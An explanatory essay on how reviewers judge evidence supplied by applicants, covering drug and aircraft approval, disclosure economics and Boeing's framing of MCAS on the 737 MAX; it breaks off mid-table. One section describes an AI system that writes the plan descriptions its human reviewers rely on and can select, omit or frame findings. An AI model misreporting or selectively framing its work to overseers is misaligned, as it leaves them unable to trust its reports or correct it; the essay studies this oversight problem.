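# When the applicant prepares the evidence: aircraft certification, drug trials, safety studies and AI plans

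## How a review works when the applicant supplies the evidence

Before a company can sell a new medicine, airliner or pesticide, a public authority has to agree that the product is safe enough. In most such systems, the company that designed the product also does most of the testing and submits the results with its own account of what they show. Officials then decide based on that material. The same thing happens without a regulator when a manager asks headquarters to fund a project and attaches the figures.

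The applicant is the party that wants approval and supplies the evidence for it. It may be a manufacturer, a drug company, an AI developer or an AI system. The reviewer is the person or body that decides whether to approve. The evidence file is everything the applicant submits, including data, analyses, descriptions and arguments. The reviewer usually has less time than the applicant had and knows the product less well.

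American drug approval follows this pattern closely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that a company must first test its drug and then send the agency evidence that the drug is safe and effective, which a team of agency staff reviews. According to the FDA's *What is the approval process for a new prescription drug?*, the application includes the test results, manufacturing information and the company's proposed label.

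Aircraft makers face similar rules. To get a design approved by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a manufacturer must submit the design, test reports and computations showing that it meets the requirements, and a signed statement that the manufacturer has complied (FAA, 2014). The applicant also makes the required test flights, and must give the FAA a flight test report before those flights begin (FAA, 2012). As of February 2026, the FAA still required applicants to certify their own compliance.

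### Why applicants produce the evidence

In the United States, the requirement that drug companies supply evidence to the regulator grew out of disasters. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) sketches the history. A 1906 law set penalties for adulterating or mislabelling medicines, but companies still decided for themselves when to start selling. In 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, killed some 106 people, Congress made companies submit safety data before marketing a drug. Thalidomide, which caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, led to the 1962 amendments. According to the FDA, these also required a company to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug worked. Both laws increased what companies had to prove and left them responsible for producing the evidence.

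One reason applicants supply the evidence is that they have the burden of proof. The recitals of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a law on food-safety assessment, explain that a company must prove its product safe before selling it because, if the authorities had to prove it unsafe, it could stay on sale for as long as proof was lacking. The rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. ClientEarth (2019), an environmental law group, describes a court ruling on EU chemicals law under which an applicant who must show that no suitable alternative exists also "bears the risk" that nobody can determine whether one does.

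Money is another reason the applicant supplies the evidence. In 2017 more than a million Europeans signed a petition asking, among other things, that public authorities rather than industry commission the studies behind pesticide approvals. The European Commission refused in the *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2017), on the grounds that public money should not pay for work that helps a company put its product on the market. A single study costs from several thousand to several million euros, and a file can hold several hundred studies.

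The applicant also knows more than the regulator. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) describes how the FDA tried to find out on its own whether tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The agency's head, David Kessler, soon got far better information from inside the industry.

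### Where the applicant has control

Suppose a builder has put up a road bridge and needs the town inspector's signature before traffic can use it. The builder has worked on the bridge for three years. The inspector has a week and a file. The builder has a say at six points:

1. What to test. The builder loads the deck with lorries and runs no test of how the piers would stand up to a flood.
2. How to test it. The lorries stand still, on a dry day in August.
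3. Which results to pass on. In one of three load tests a joint slipped. The file holds the other two.
4. How to describe the thing. The application calls the bridge a replacement for the old one, which is true, and which puts it into the town's shorter procedure. It would be just as true to call it a new design with half as many piers.
5. To whom to send it. The builder could file with the river authority or with the roads office, and picks the roads office, where nobody knows much about piers.
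6. Who argues that the evidence suffices. The builder's engineer writes the last chapter, which concludes that the bridge is safe for twenty-tonne lorries. The inspector looks for faults in that argument and never has to build one of her own.

Every sentence in the file is true.

Regulators take away some of this control, more at some stages than at others. EU legislation lists the studies that a pesticide file must contain, and the laboratories have to follow international test protocols. The applicant must also include the published scientific literature on the substance. Applicants have more freedom over how studies are designed. A 2019 EU law lets the food-safety authority advise a company on what an application must contain, but for a first approval that advice doesn't cover how to design the studies, which "remains the applicant's responsibility". The same law makes it harder for applicants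 to leave out unwelcome results. Companies and the laboratories they hire must notify the authority of studies when they commission or carry them out, so there is a record of each study whatever it finds. Missing results are also the central problem in the history of unpublished drug trials.

The law sometimes lets applicants choose their reviewer, as in the bridge story. According to the European Commission, a company seeking a first approval for a pesticide ingredient can choose which member state carries out the initial evaluation. The other member states and the food-safety authority then check that evaluation. For renewals, which make up most of the work, the Commission assigns the member state.

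An applicant can also send too much evidence. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that American administrative law encourages participants to submit more information than necessary, because neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter it. The builder could include the test in which the joint slipped but put it on page 900, where the reviewer might miss it.

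Control over testing matters even when the applicant hides nothing. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an applicant pays for research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. The reviewer gains G from approving a good product and loses L from approving a bad one. Both see every result. In one version of the game, the applicant decides when to stop testing and then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. If p is the probability, given the results so far, that the product is good, the reviewer does better by approving than refusing when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L/(G + L). The applicant stops testing as soon as p reaches that threshold, or gives up if the results go badly enough.

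Suppose a bad bridge loses the town nine times what a good one gains it, so that the threshold is 0.9, and suppose half of all bridges are good. If testing costs nothing, the builder continues until p either reaches 0.9 or falls to zero. Since p must average out at its starting value of 0.5, it reaches 0.9 in five cases out of nine. Every good bridge passes, and so does one bad bridge in nine. The gains and losses from approved bridges cancel on average, leaving the town no better off than if the inspector had refused them all. This happens even though she saw every result and made no mistake, because the builder chose when to stop testing. An inspector who could fix a stricter standard in advance would do much better, because with free testing she could demand near certainty and get it.

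But testing is expensive, and that largely reverses the ranking. An applicant who pays for research gives up on doubtful products sooner than would be best for society, and sooner still when the reviewer can keep asking for more. Even a reviewer who considers only her own interests does better to commit to a lower standard than she would otherwise insist on, so that the applicant keeps going. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough, society can be better off leaving the applicant in charge. So there is a case for applicant control beyond convenience, at least where the results are open to everyone.

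### Information asymmetry

The applicant usually knows things relevant to the decision that the reviewer does not, a situation called information asymmetry. Some of these are facts about the product, and others are about how the applicant prepared the file, such as which tests it ran, which it considered and dropped, and what its first draft of the conclusion was.

Coglianese and colleagues explain why regulators find it so hard to learn what firms know. Firms learn about the risks of their products from their own testing, from complaints by customers and workers, and from knowing how the products are made. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about those of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before the government did or could have. A regulator can demand information only where the law allows it, and it has to know what to ask for. Firms rarely volunteer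 more than a precise question requires, so an official who does not yet know what the problem is needs someone who will answer follow-up questions and supply the background.

Coglianese and colleagues mostly treat the firm as choosing between full disclosure and silence. They set aside selective release and framing to keep the incentives clear, and acknowledge that this leaves out many subtleties. But an applicant can hardly stay silent, since it has to submit something to get approval, and most of the problems come from how it selects and frames the evidence it submits.

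### Lying, capture, incompetence and shared ignorance

When a reviewer approves something that later fails, people reach for other explanations, and sometimes those are right.

Lying is one way to exploit an information asymmetry. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The builder would have lied by writing that the joints held in all three tests. Leaving out the third test was not a lie under this definition, because the builder made no statement about it. A true but misleading statement is not a lie either. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that her ex has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but does not mention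 that she went out with him the night before. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call actively using true statements to create a false impression "paltering", and distinguish it from passively omitting relevant facts. Some philosophers prefer a wider definition that would count all of these as lies.

Critics of the EU pesticide system worry that laboratories will produce results that please the companies paying them. The European Commission replied that inspectors visit the laboratories and that any laboratory caught manipulating results loses its certification. These measures are a sensible defence against falsified data, but they help much less when a study is honest and well run but addresses the wrong question.

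In regulatory capture, the reviewer typically knows enough to refuse but gives in. The inspector has seen the third test, understands what a slipping joint means, and signs because the builder has offered her a job. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more broadly, as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. One signature would not establish capture in this sense. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, to demonstrate a shift away from it, and to show that the industry deliberately did something that could have caused the shift. They think people diagnose capture far too readily. A rule may suit an industry by coincidence, through bureaucratic drift or mistakes, or as a side effect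 of serving the public.

Capture and information asymmetry can overlap. An industry that steers its regulator for years by controlling what the regulator learns could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture even if no official ever knowingly gave way, and Wagner's phrase "information capture" refers to something like this. It still makes sense to ask what the reviewer knew at the time, because more disclosure would help an inspector from whom information was withheld but not one who had already decided to sign.

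Incompetence means the reviewer had what she needed and failed to use it. For example, the third test is in the file, on page four, with a graph, and she does not see what it implies. Incompetence is harder to judge if the test is on page 900. European authorities published more than 6,000 pages on the weedkiller glyphosate alone, and with that much material it is difficult to say whether a reviewer who overlooks something is careless or overwhelmed.

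Sometimes neither side foresees a consequence. Perhaps the steel turns brittle in a way that no metallurgist has yet described. The builder who certified it was mistaken, not lying, and a disclosure rule would not have helped because the builder had nothing to disclose. The flood test that the builder never ran is different. Nobody knows how the piers would behave, but the builder knows that nobody has tested them and may know why. Coglianese and colleagues remark that for a firm "ignorance is a virtue" when knowledge would bring pressure to make costly changes. If one party chooses to remain ignorant and the other does not know about that ignorance, there is still an information asymmetry.

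A single failure can combine several of these causes. For example, a bridge might fail after the builder left out a test, the inspector forgot to ask about floods, her superior wanted the bridge open before the election, and the steel had a flaw nobody knew about. Accounts of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months, mix such explanations, and separating them requires reading the documents.

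### When the applicant is an AI system

When an AI system proposes a plan and also writes the plan description (the account of the plan and its consequences that its human reviewers read), it holds all six points of control. It decides which options to examine, how to examine them, which findings to report, what to call the plan, when and to whom to present it, and how to argue that it is good enough. The closest parallel in the economics of approval is a manager with a project to propose, a case that Henry and Ottaviani (2014) included in an earlier draft of their paper. But a manager has colleagues who watched the work, and a drug company has employees and outside laboratories that a regulator can question. The AI system may have done the work alone, and faster than anyone could retrace it. Even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone, it can know more about the plan than its reviewers do.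 They then have to judge how far to rely on a plan description when only the system that wrote it is in a position to know what it leaves out.

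## What a reviewer can infer from what is left out

The bridge inspector's file holds two good load tests, but the builder has kept back a third, in which a joint slipped. If the inspector knew that there had been three tests, she could infer that the missing result was probably bad, because a builder with a good result would have sent it in. Two economists showed in 1981 that, under strict conditions, a reviewer who reasons this way can get the applicant to disclose everything, even if the reviewer has no power to demand it. Those conditions rarely all hold, and later economists worked out what happens when one of them fails.

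### The unravelling argument

Suppose the builder knows from a test exactly what load the bridge will bear: 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tonnes. The inspector considers all five equally likely. The town pays in proportion to the load the inspector expects the bridge to bear, and the builder can either submit the test certificate or withhold it.

If every builder kept quiet, the inspector would expect 30 tonnes, the average of the five. Builders with 40- or 50-tonne bridges would lose money that way, so they send in their certificates. Any builder who stays quiet must then have a bridge of 10, 20 or 30 tonnes, and the inspector's estimate drops to 20. Now the builder of the 30-tonne bridge does better by disclosing. That leaves 10 and 20, with an average of 15, so the 20-tonne builder discloses too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the 10-tonne builder silent, so the inspector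 can infer that a bridge without a certificate is the weakest.

Vague statements don't help the applicant either. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. A box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. A box with no label holds none. Grossman chose a monopolist who would never meet the same customer again, since that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. He asked what a law compelling disclosure would add to a law against lying, and found that it adds nothing in this setting.

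Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a more general proof, for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. The salesman can always show the buyer everything, so he will conceal data only if that leaves her with at least as good an opinion of the product. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average. If some salesmen got a better opinion than their products deserved, others would get a worse one, and those others would have disclosed everything. So no salesman gets a better opinion than full disclosure would have given him. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and had regulators in mind as well as shoppers.

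The argument depends on four conditions:

1. The reviewer can verify whatever the applicant discloses.
2. Disclosure costs the applicant nothing.
3. The reviewer knows that the applicant has the information.
4. The reviewer assumes the worst about anything missing, and the applicant expects her to.

Milgrom's salesman also has more reason to disclose because the buyer decides how much to buy, so a slightly better opinion always earns him a slightly bigger order. Approval is usually yes or no. Suppose the inspector will approve any bridge she expects to bear at least 25 tonnes, and before the file arrives she expects 30. If she approves on that basis, the builder of a 50-tonne bridge gains nothing by sending in the certificate, and the builder of a 10-tonne bridge can get approval by withholding his. She can restore disclosure by putting the burden of proof on the applicant and refusing every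 application that comes without a certificate. The builders of the three stronger bridges will then send theirs in, and she will be right to refuse the others.

Costs weaken the result in a different way. *Communication games between managers and market* (Jiang, 2025) sets out a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure is truthful but costs the firm an amount c, for example because competitors learn from it. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and an applicant with quality t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. That applicant gets t − c by disclosing and t/2, the average quality of everyone below t, by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of results hidden, and a cost of 0.5 keeps all of them hidden. A reviewer who sees no disclosure can't tell a terrible result from one that was merely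 not worth the cost of disclosing. Firms do invoke such costs. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* (Smith) cites research showing that companies often redact the contracts they have to file with the US securities regulator.

Asking a second party for evidence can leave the person deciding worse off than with one source, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. This can happen when disclosing is costly, because each party may reveal less if it expects the other to reveal more. When concealing is costly, the parties can instead lead each other to reveal more.

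### Claims that nobody can check

A patient can check a doctor's claim about which medical school he attended, but she can't check his claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", an example from Grossman, partly because nobody knows what "best" means here. Economists call statements that are free to make and impossible to verify "cheap talk".

When the decision is yes or no and the applicant always wants a yes, the reviewer learns nothing from assurances that can't be checked. If a particular assurance got bridges approved, every builder would give it, whether or not their bridge was safe.

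Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that two sides can communicate some information if their interests are close enough. Suppose the inspector wants to give each bridge a grade equal to its true quality, again anywhere from 0 to 1, and the builder wants a grade 0.1 above the truth. Precise claims fail because the builder would inflate them and the inspector would discount them. But the builder can credibly call a bridge "weak" if its quality is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above. The inspector answers with the average of each group, 0.15 or 0.65. A builder whose bridge is worth exactly 0.3 would like a grade of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Builders with worse bridges prefer "weak", and those with better ones prefer "strong". If the builder wanted grades 0.25 or more above the truth, the inspector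 could learn nothing from either word.

So a reviewer can learn very little from an applicant's opinion alone that its product is safe, even if the opinion is sincere, unless the applicant shares most of the reviewer's aims. Grossman suggested that sellers offer a warranty instead when quality is too hard to describe or verify but failure is easy to observe. Buyers can then treat anything less than a full warranty as an admission of lower quality. The bridge builder might promise to pay for any collapse, but this works only up to the amount the builder can pay, which may not be enough if the bridge is full of lorries.

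### When the applicant may have nothing to disclose

An inspector who isn't sure whether the builder ran a third test can no longer treat its absence as proof of a bad result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. One answer, which became a standard model, is that investors don't know whether the manager has any information. Managers who have none can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no information.

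Let quality again be uniform between 0 and 1, and let p now stand for the probability that the applicant is informed, meaning that it knows the quality of its product. An informed applicant discloses when quality is above some threshold t and otherwise stays silent. An uninformed applicant has to stay silent. The reviewer therefore hears nothing from two groups:

- uninformed applicants, a share 1 − p of the total, whose average quality is 1/2;
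- informed applicants with quality below t, a share p·t, whose average quality is t/2.

The average quality behind silence is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

An applicant exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns t, and silence, which earns this average. Setting the average equal to t and rearranging gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

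The positive solution simplifies to t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). When p = 0.5, t is about 0.41, and when p = 0.9, t is about 0.24. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants.

| Chance that the applicant is informed | Threshold t | Silent applicants | With nothing to disclose | Hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 707 | 500 | 207 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 316 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

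Raising p, the share of applicants who are informed, from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly increases the number who hide a result, though the hidden results are worse on average. Unravelling returns only as p gets very close to 1. Even when 99% of applicants are informed, 9% of all applicants still hide a bad result.

The reviewer's estimates in this model are correct on average. Jiang describes her as giving silence some "benefit of doubt", and applicants with bad news exploit it. As a result, she undervalues honest applicants who know nothing. Their products average 0.5, but at p = 0.9 she values them at 0.24. Smith notes a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest average that any pattern of withholding could produce. A reviewer who doesn't know the applicant's strategy can therefore follow a fairly simple rule, which is to work out the pattern that gives the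 lowest average and assume the applicant is using it.

An applicant with a better reputation may be able to withhold a result that a less trusted one would have to show. A reviewer who starts with a more favourable view of likely quality will also give a higher estimate when a result is missing, so the threshold above which the applicant gains by disclosing a result stays the same or rises.

An applicant can hide bad results in the same way when its tests are sometimes inconclusive. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller has a test that occasionally gives no answer. The seller announces high quality and says nothing about low quality, so the buyer can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. Some information always stays hidden in such settings. Smith suggests that a model like Dye's fits drug development well, because clinical trials produce verifiable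 results at times that outsiders can't predict.

Reviewers can use outside sources to find out what was left out. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered what happens when investors learn bad news independently. Managers who had kept quiet may then release information showing that matters are less bad than people fear, which reveals that they had it all along. Similarly, if a bridge like the builder's washed away nearby, the builder might produce a mediocre flood test he had withheld. The inspector could also try to learn in advance which tests the builder has run. A public register of drug trials makes this possible by recording that a trial exists before anyone knows its result, and the EU's rules on notifying food-safety studies work in a similar way.

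### When the applicant designs the test

An applicant that has to disclose everything can still choose what to find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, but the judge can see what he chose, and he must report the result truthfully.

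Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and completely clears the other 40. When a result points to guilt, the judge correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is one half, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60 people.

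The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons flawlessly, but she decides only 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody without looking at the evidence. All the benefit of the evidence goes to the prosecutor, who made it just strong enough for her to convict.

A stricter judge would limit the damage. If she required a 90% chance of guilt, the prosecutor could convict only about three innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. A judge who would privately settle for 50% would therefore get about 97 cases right if she could commit to requiring 90%. Robertson found that a prosecutor still gains from persuasion when the judge fears wrongful convictions far more than wrongful acquittals, as long as the prosecutor doesn't underestimate how much more. An investigation designed for a 50% standard produces no convictions if the judge turns out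 to require 60%. An applicant unsure of the standard therefore has some reason to run a better test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume an honest report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* instead supposes that, with some probability, the interested party gets to write the report itself. Suppose the prosecutor can dictate the result in a fifth of cases, and the judge knows this but can't tell which. He dictates "guilty" for 14 of the 70 innocent defendants. He then makes the genuine investigation more rigorous, so that it wrongly reports guilt for only 16 of the other 56. In total, 30 innocent defendants are again reported guilty, and the judge again convicts 60 people. The risk of a doctored report doesn't reduce his convictions until he can dictate more than three in seven reports, when she stops believing any of them. A reviewer could therefore be right that most of the reports are genuine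 and that the genuine tests are rigorous, and still do no better than with no evidence.

### Who should control the research

The prosecutor can design any investigation he likes, a freedom few applicants have. Henry and Ottaviani show that an applicant can get nearly the same result without it. In their model, the applicant can only continue an ordinary test or stop it, but the result approaches the prosecutor's as research becomes cheap and delay harmless. The bridge builder who tested until the evidence just met the inspector's standard used the same strategy.

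They compare three arrangements and loosely match them to stages in the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't ask for more research, so the company in effect decided when the evidence was complete. The 1938 law led to a regulator that could keep asking for more research. After 1962, the FDA could set testing standards before the research began, which the authors treat as a commitment to a fixed standard.

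A regulator who commits in advance to a lower standard helps companies as well as herself, because their drugs are then more likely to be approved. But she doesn't count what companies gain from approval, so when costs are high or delays are long, her standard can become so strict that too few bad drugs get through, meaning that excluding them does society more harm than good.

The advice to be lenient has an exception. A regulator who also considers the cost of research to society may do best to commit to a stricter standard than she would otherwise apply, to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs on patients.

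The case for letting applicants control research holds only if a register or some other rule stops them from hiding results they dislike. Otherwise an applicant could choose the test most likely to win approval and then withhold a bad result, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether there was any result to report.

### How people respond to silence

The fourth condition, full scepticism, is psychological, and economists have tested it in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acts on what she has seen. Theory predicts unravelling, but senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld.

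The experimenters also asked players what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. So senders withheld information because they correctly expected receivers not to penalize them for it, not because they misunderstood the game.

Credulous reviewers can have the same effect on disclosure as uninformed applicants. Suppose every applicant is informed, half of all reviewers treat silence as a sign of average quality, 0.5, and the other half draw the right conclusion from it. An applicant that doesn't know which kind of reviewer it will face stays silent whenever its quality is below one third. Dye's model gives the same threshold when all reviewers are fully rational and a quarter of applicants are uninformed. Someone who saw only which results applicants disclosed might not be able to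 tell whether reviewers were rational or credulous.

Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback", a qualification that probably matters a good deal outside the laboratory. Receivers who repeatedly learn what was withheld from them may become more suspicious. A bridge inspector who approves a dozen bridges in her career, most of which stand up, gets almost no such feedback.

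Smith reports that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma studied real firms and found that managers forecast bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. These motives should be stronger for an applicant that will later submit another product, and weaker for one that needs a single approval and expects nobody to discover what it left out.

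### When the reviewer does not know which tests were possible

The unravelling argument depends on the inspector knowing what is missing, or at least that something might be. If it never occurs to her that floods can undermine piers, she won't notice that the file has no flood test, so she can't infer anything from its absence. She keeps her original opinion of the bridge, and the builder can hide every result that would have lowered it.

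A reviewer makes a milder version of this mistake when she thinks of the test but underestimates how likely the applicant is to have run it. In Dye's model, suppose that nine applicants in ten are informed but the reviewer believes only half are. She values silence at 0.41, so informed applicants withhold any result below 0.41. The true average among applicants who stay silent is about 0.27. Her reasoning is correct, but her estimate is about 50% too high.

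Not knowing how many tests the applicant ran is just as damaging. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's results. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result she has seen. This works if she knows how many results there are. Suppose that test scores for a mediocre bridge are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Three tests will average about 50, but the best three out of ten will average about 82. An inspector who sees three scores around 82 can't tell from them whether the bridge is excellent or the builder tested a mediocre one many times and reported the best three scores. Milgrom noted that the number of results might be impossible to verify, but did not explore that case.

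The prosecutor's judge also needs to know what the investigation was. If she sees only "guilty" and trusts it, the prosecutor can choose an investigation that always produces that result, and she convicts all 100 defendants. If she assumes he has done this, she ignores the evidence and acquits all 100, including the 30 who are guilty. There may also be no good way to describe to her the set of possible states of the world, which the model takes as given. Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion* applies the model to the dangers of persuasive AI, and the discussion there includes the objection that defining this set would usually be impossible in practice.

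In Henry and Ottaviani's terms, a reviewer who can't name the research she is missing can't ask for it or write a standard that requires it. Whatever powers the law gives her, she can then only accept or refuse what the applicant submits. Her ignorance of tests matters except in cheap talk, where no test supports the applicant's claims.

Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". An inspector could require the builder to sign such a statement and list every test the firm ran, considered or abandoned, with a penalty if the list is incomplete. The builder would then be lying if the slipped joint were left out, but the list would still lack the flood test that nobody thought of. The inspector would need to know what kind of bridge she was looking at to think of that test herself, and she relies largely on the builder's description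 for that.

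## How a true description lowered scrutiny of the Boeing 737 MAX

A reviewer told that a product is a small change to an old one will probably check it for the old one's problems. Boeing accurately described part of its 737 MAX airliner to regulators in this way. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing another 157.

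On both flights, a sensor gave false readings, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. Few MAX pilots had heard of MCAS before the first crash, although Boeing had told the FAA about it by name years earlier. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what else Boeing said and to whom. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

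### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320, and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground. Engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, had 17 inches of ground clearance, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. To make room, Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher.

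This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The manoeuvres the FAA requires for certification include a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. As the pilot pulls back on the control column, the resistance has to change smoothly. On the MAX it slackened, and the nose tended to pitch up. Airline passengers should never experience such a turn, but the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft that handled badly in one.

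Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings. When those proved inadequate, it turned to software, MCAS. MCAS took the angle of attack from a sensor near the nose and, if the angle was too high, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights, and never compared their readings. The original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

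Boeing had already fitted a system also called MCAS to a military tanker, the KC-46. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. A pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX, MCAS could activate repeatedly, and pilots had to stop it with the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the stabiliser's motor keeps running when it shouldn't.

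### Choosing what to call it

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX after very little training. The FAA grades the extra training for a new version of an aircraft from Level A to Level E. A pilot can complete Level B in a matter of hours on a computer or tablet, while Level D generally requires a session in a full flight simulator. Simulators cost millions of dollars, and pilots can't fly passengers while they train in them. Boeing later estimated that it had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training. On 4 May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, reminded senior colleagues that the limit was 16 hours of Level B. He listed threats to that limit, including a change that resulted from adding MCAS.

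Later that month, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss the name MCAS. According to the House committee, an entry in a company database recorded the problem as cost, because every "new buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training. The entry included a suggestion to drop the name and cover the function under "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an automatic system on the older 737 that also moved the stabiliser.

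By 7 June the group planned instead to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. They would make sure that a presentation to the European regulator used the same description. An employee who summarised the discussion in an email warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group also consulted a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf, who agreed with the plan.

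The committee, one of Boeing's harshest critics, accepts that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But no commercial aircraft had carried MCAS before, and it used the stabiliser for a new purpose, changing how the control column felt to the pilot. The group therefore had at least two accurate descriptions to choose from, and it chose based on how much work each would bring.

This is framing, which means choosing among true descriptions the one that leads the reviewer to a particular judgement or level of scrutiny. An applicant can frame a product without withholding facts or, unlike in paltering, creating a false impression. MCAS was an addition to Speed Trim, so an FAA engineer who believed that description believed something true. But a regulator can't examine every part of an airliner with equal care, so it gives most of its attention to whatever is new, and it learns what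 is new mainly from the applicant. An engineer who heard MCAS described as an addition to an existing system would have had less reason to examine it closely.

Boeing's file included material on MCAS, and nothing seemed to be missing. Regulators can force applicants to disclose information by treating their silence with suspicion, but that doesn't help much here.

Framing can also be innocent, since every description leaves something out. An engineer might honestly group MCAS with the other system that moved the stabiliser automatically. We know more about this case because someone wrote down the reason. The FAA would have received the same file if the group had chosen the same words to spare pilots confusion.

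The link to Speed Trim also affected the cockpit. A design memo from November 2012 included a warning light for when MCAS failed to activate. Boeing left the light out, and its chief engineer for commercial aircraft later explained that the existing Speed Trim failure light covered the same function. An internal email from May 2014 suggests that staff had some doubts about this. Its author noted that an MCAS failure would count as minor if the crew got a warning and major if they didn't, and that Speed Trim was "not all that reliable". A separate light would also have let pilots know that MCAS existed.

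### The redesign and who heard about it

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly when it was close to stalling at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. It could activate from about Mach 0.2 to Mach 0.8, nearly the aircraft's whole speed range. Software written for a test manoeuvre could now act on an ordinary passenger flight, including close to the ground just after take-off and before landing.

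The FAA has one group that decides whether an aircraft is airworthy and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, that decides how much training its pilots need. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which settled a criminal charge for a time, Boeing admitted that it had told only the airworthiness group about the wider speed range. Boeing was divided similarly. Its Flight Technical Team dealt with the training group and a separate team dealt with the airworthiness group, so Boeing could tell the FAA about the redesign without informing anyone who worked on training at either organization.

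| Group | What it knew about the redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|
| FAA airworthiness staff | Boeing told them that MCAS now worked at low speed, and some FAA personnel saw it operate in test flights |
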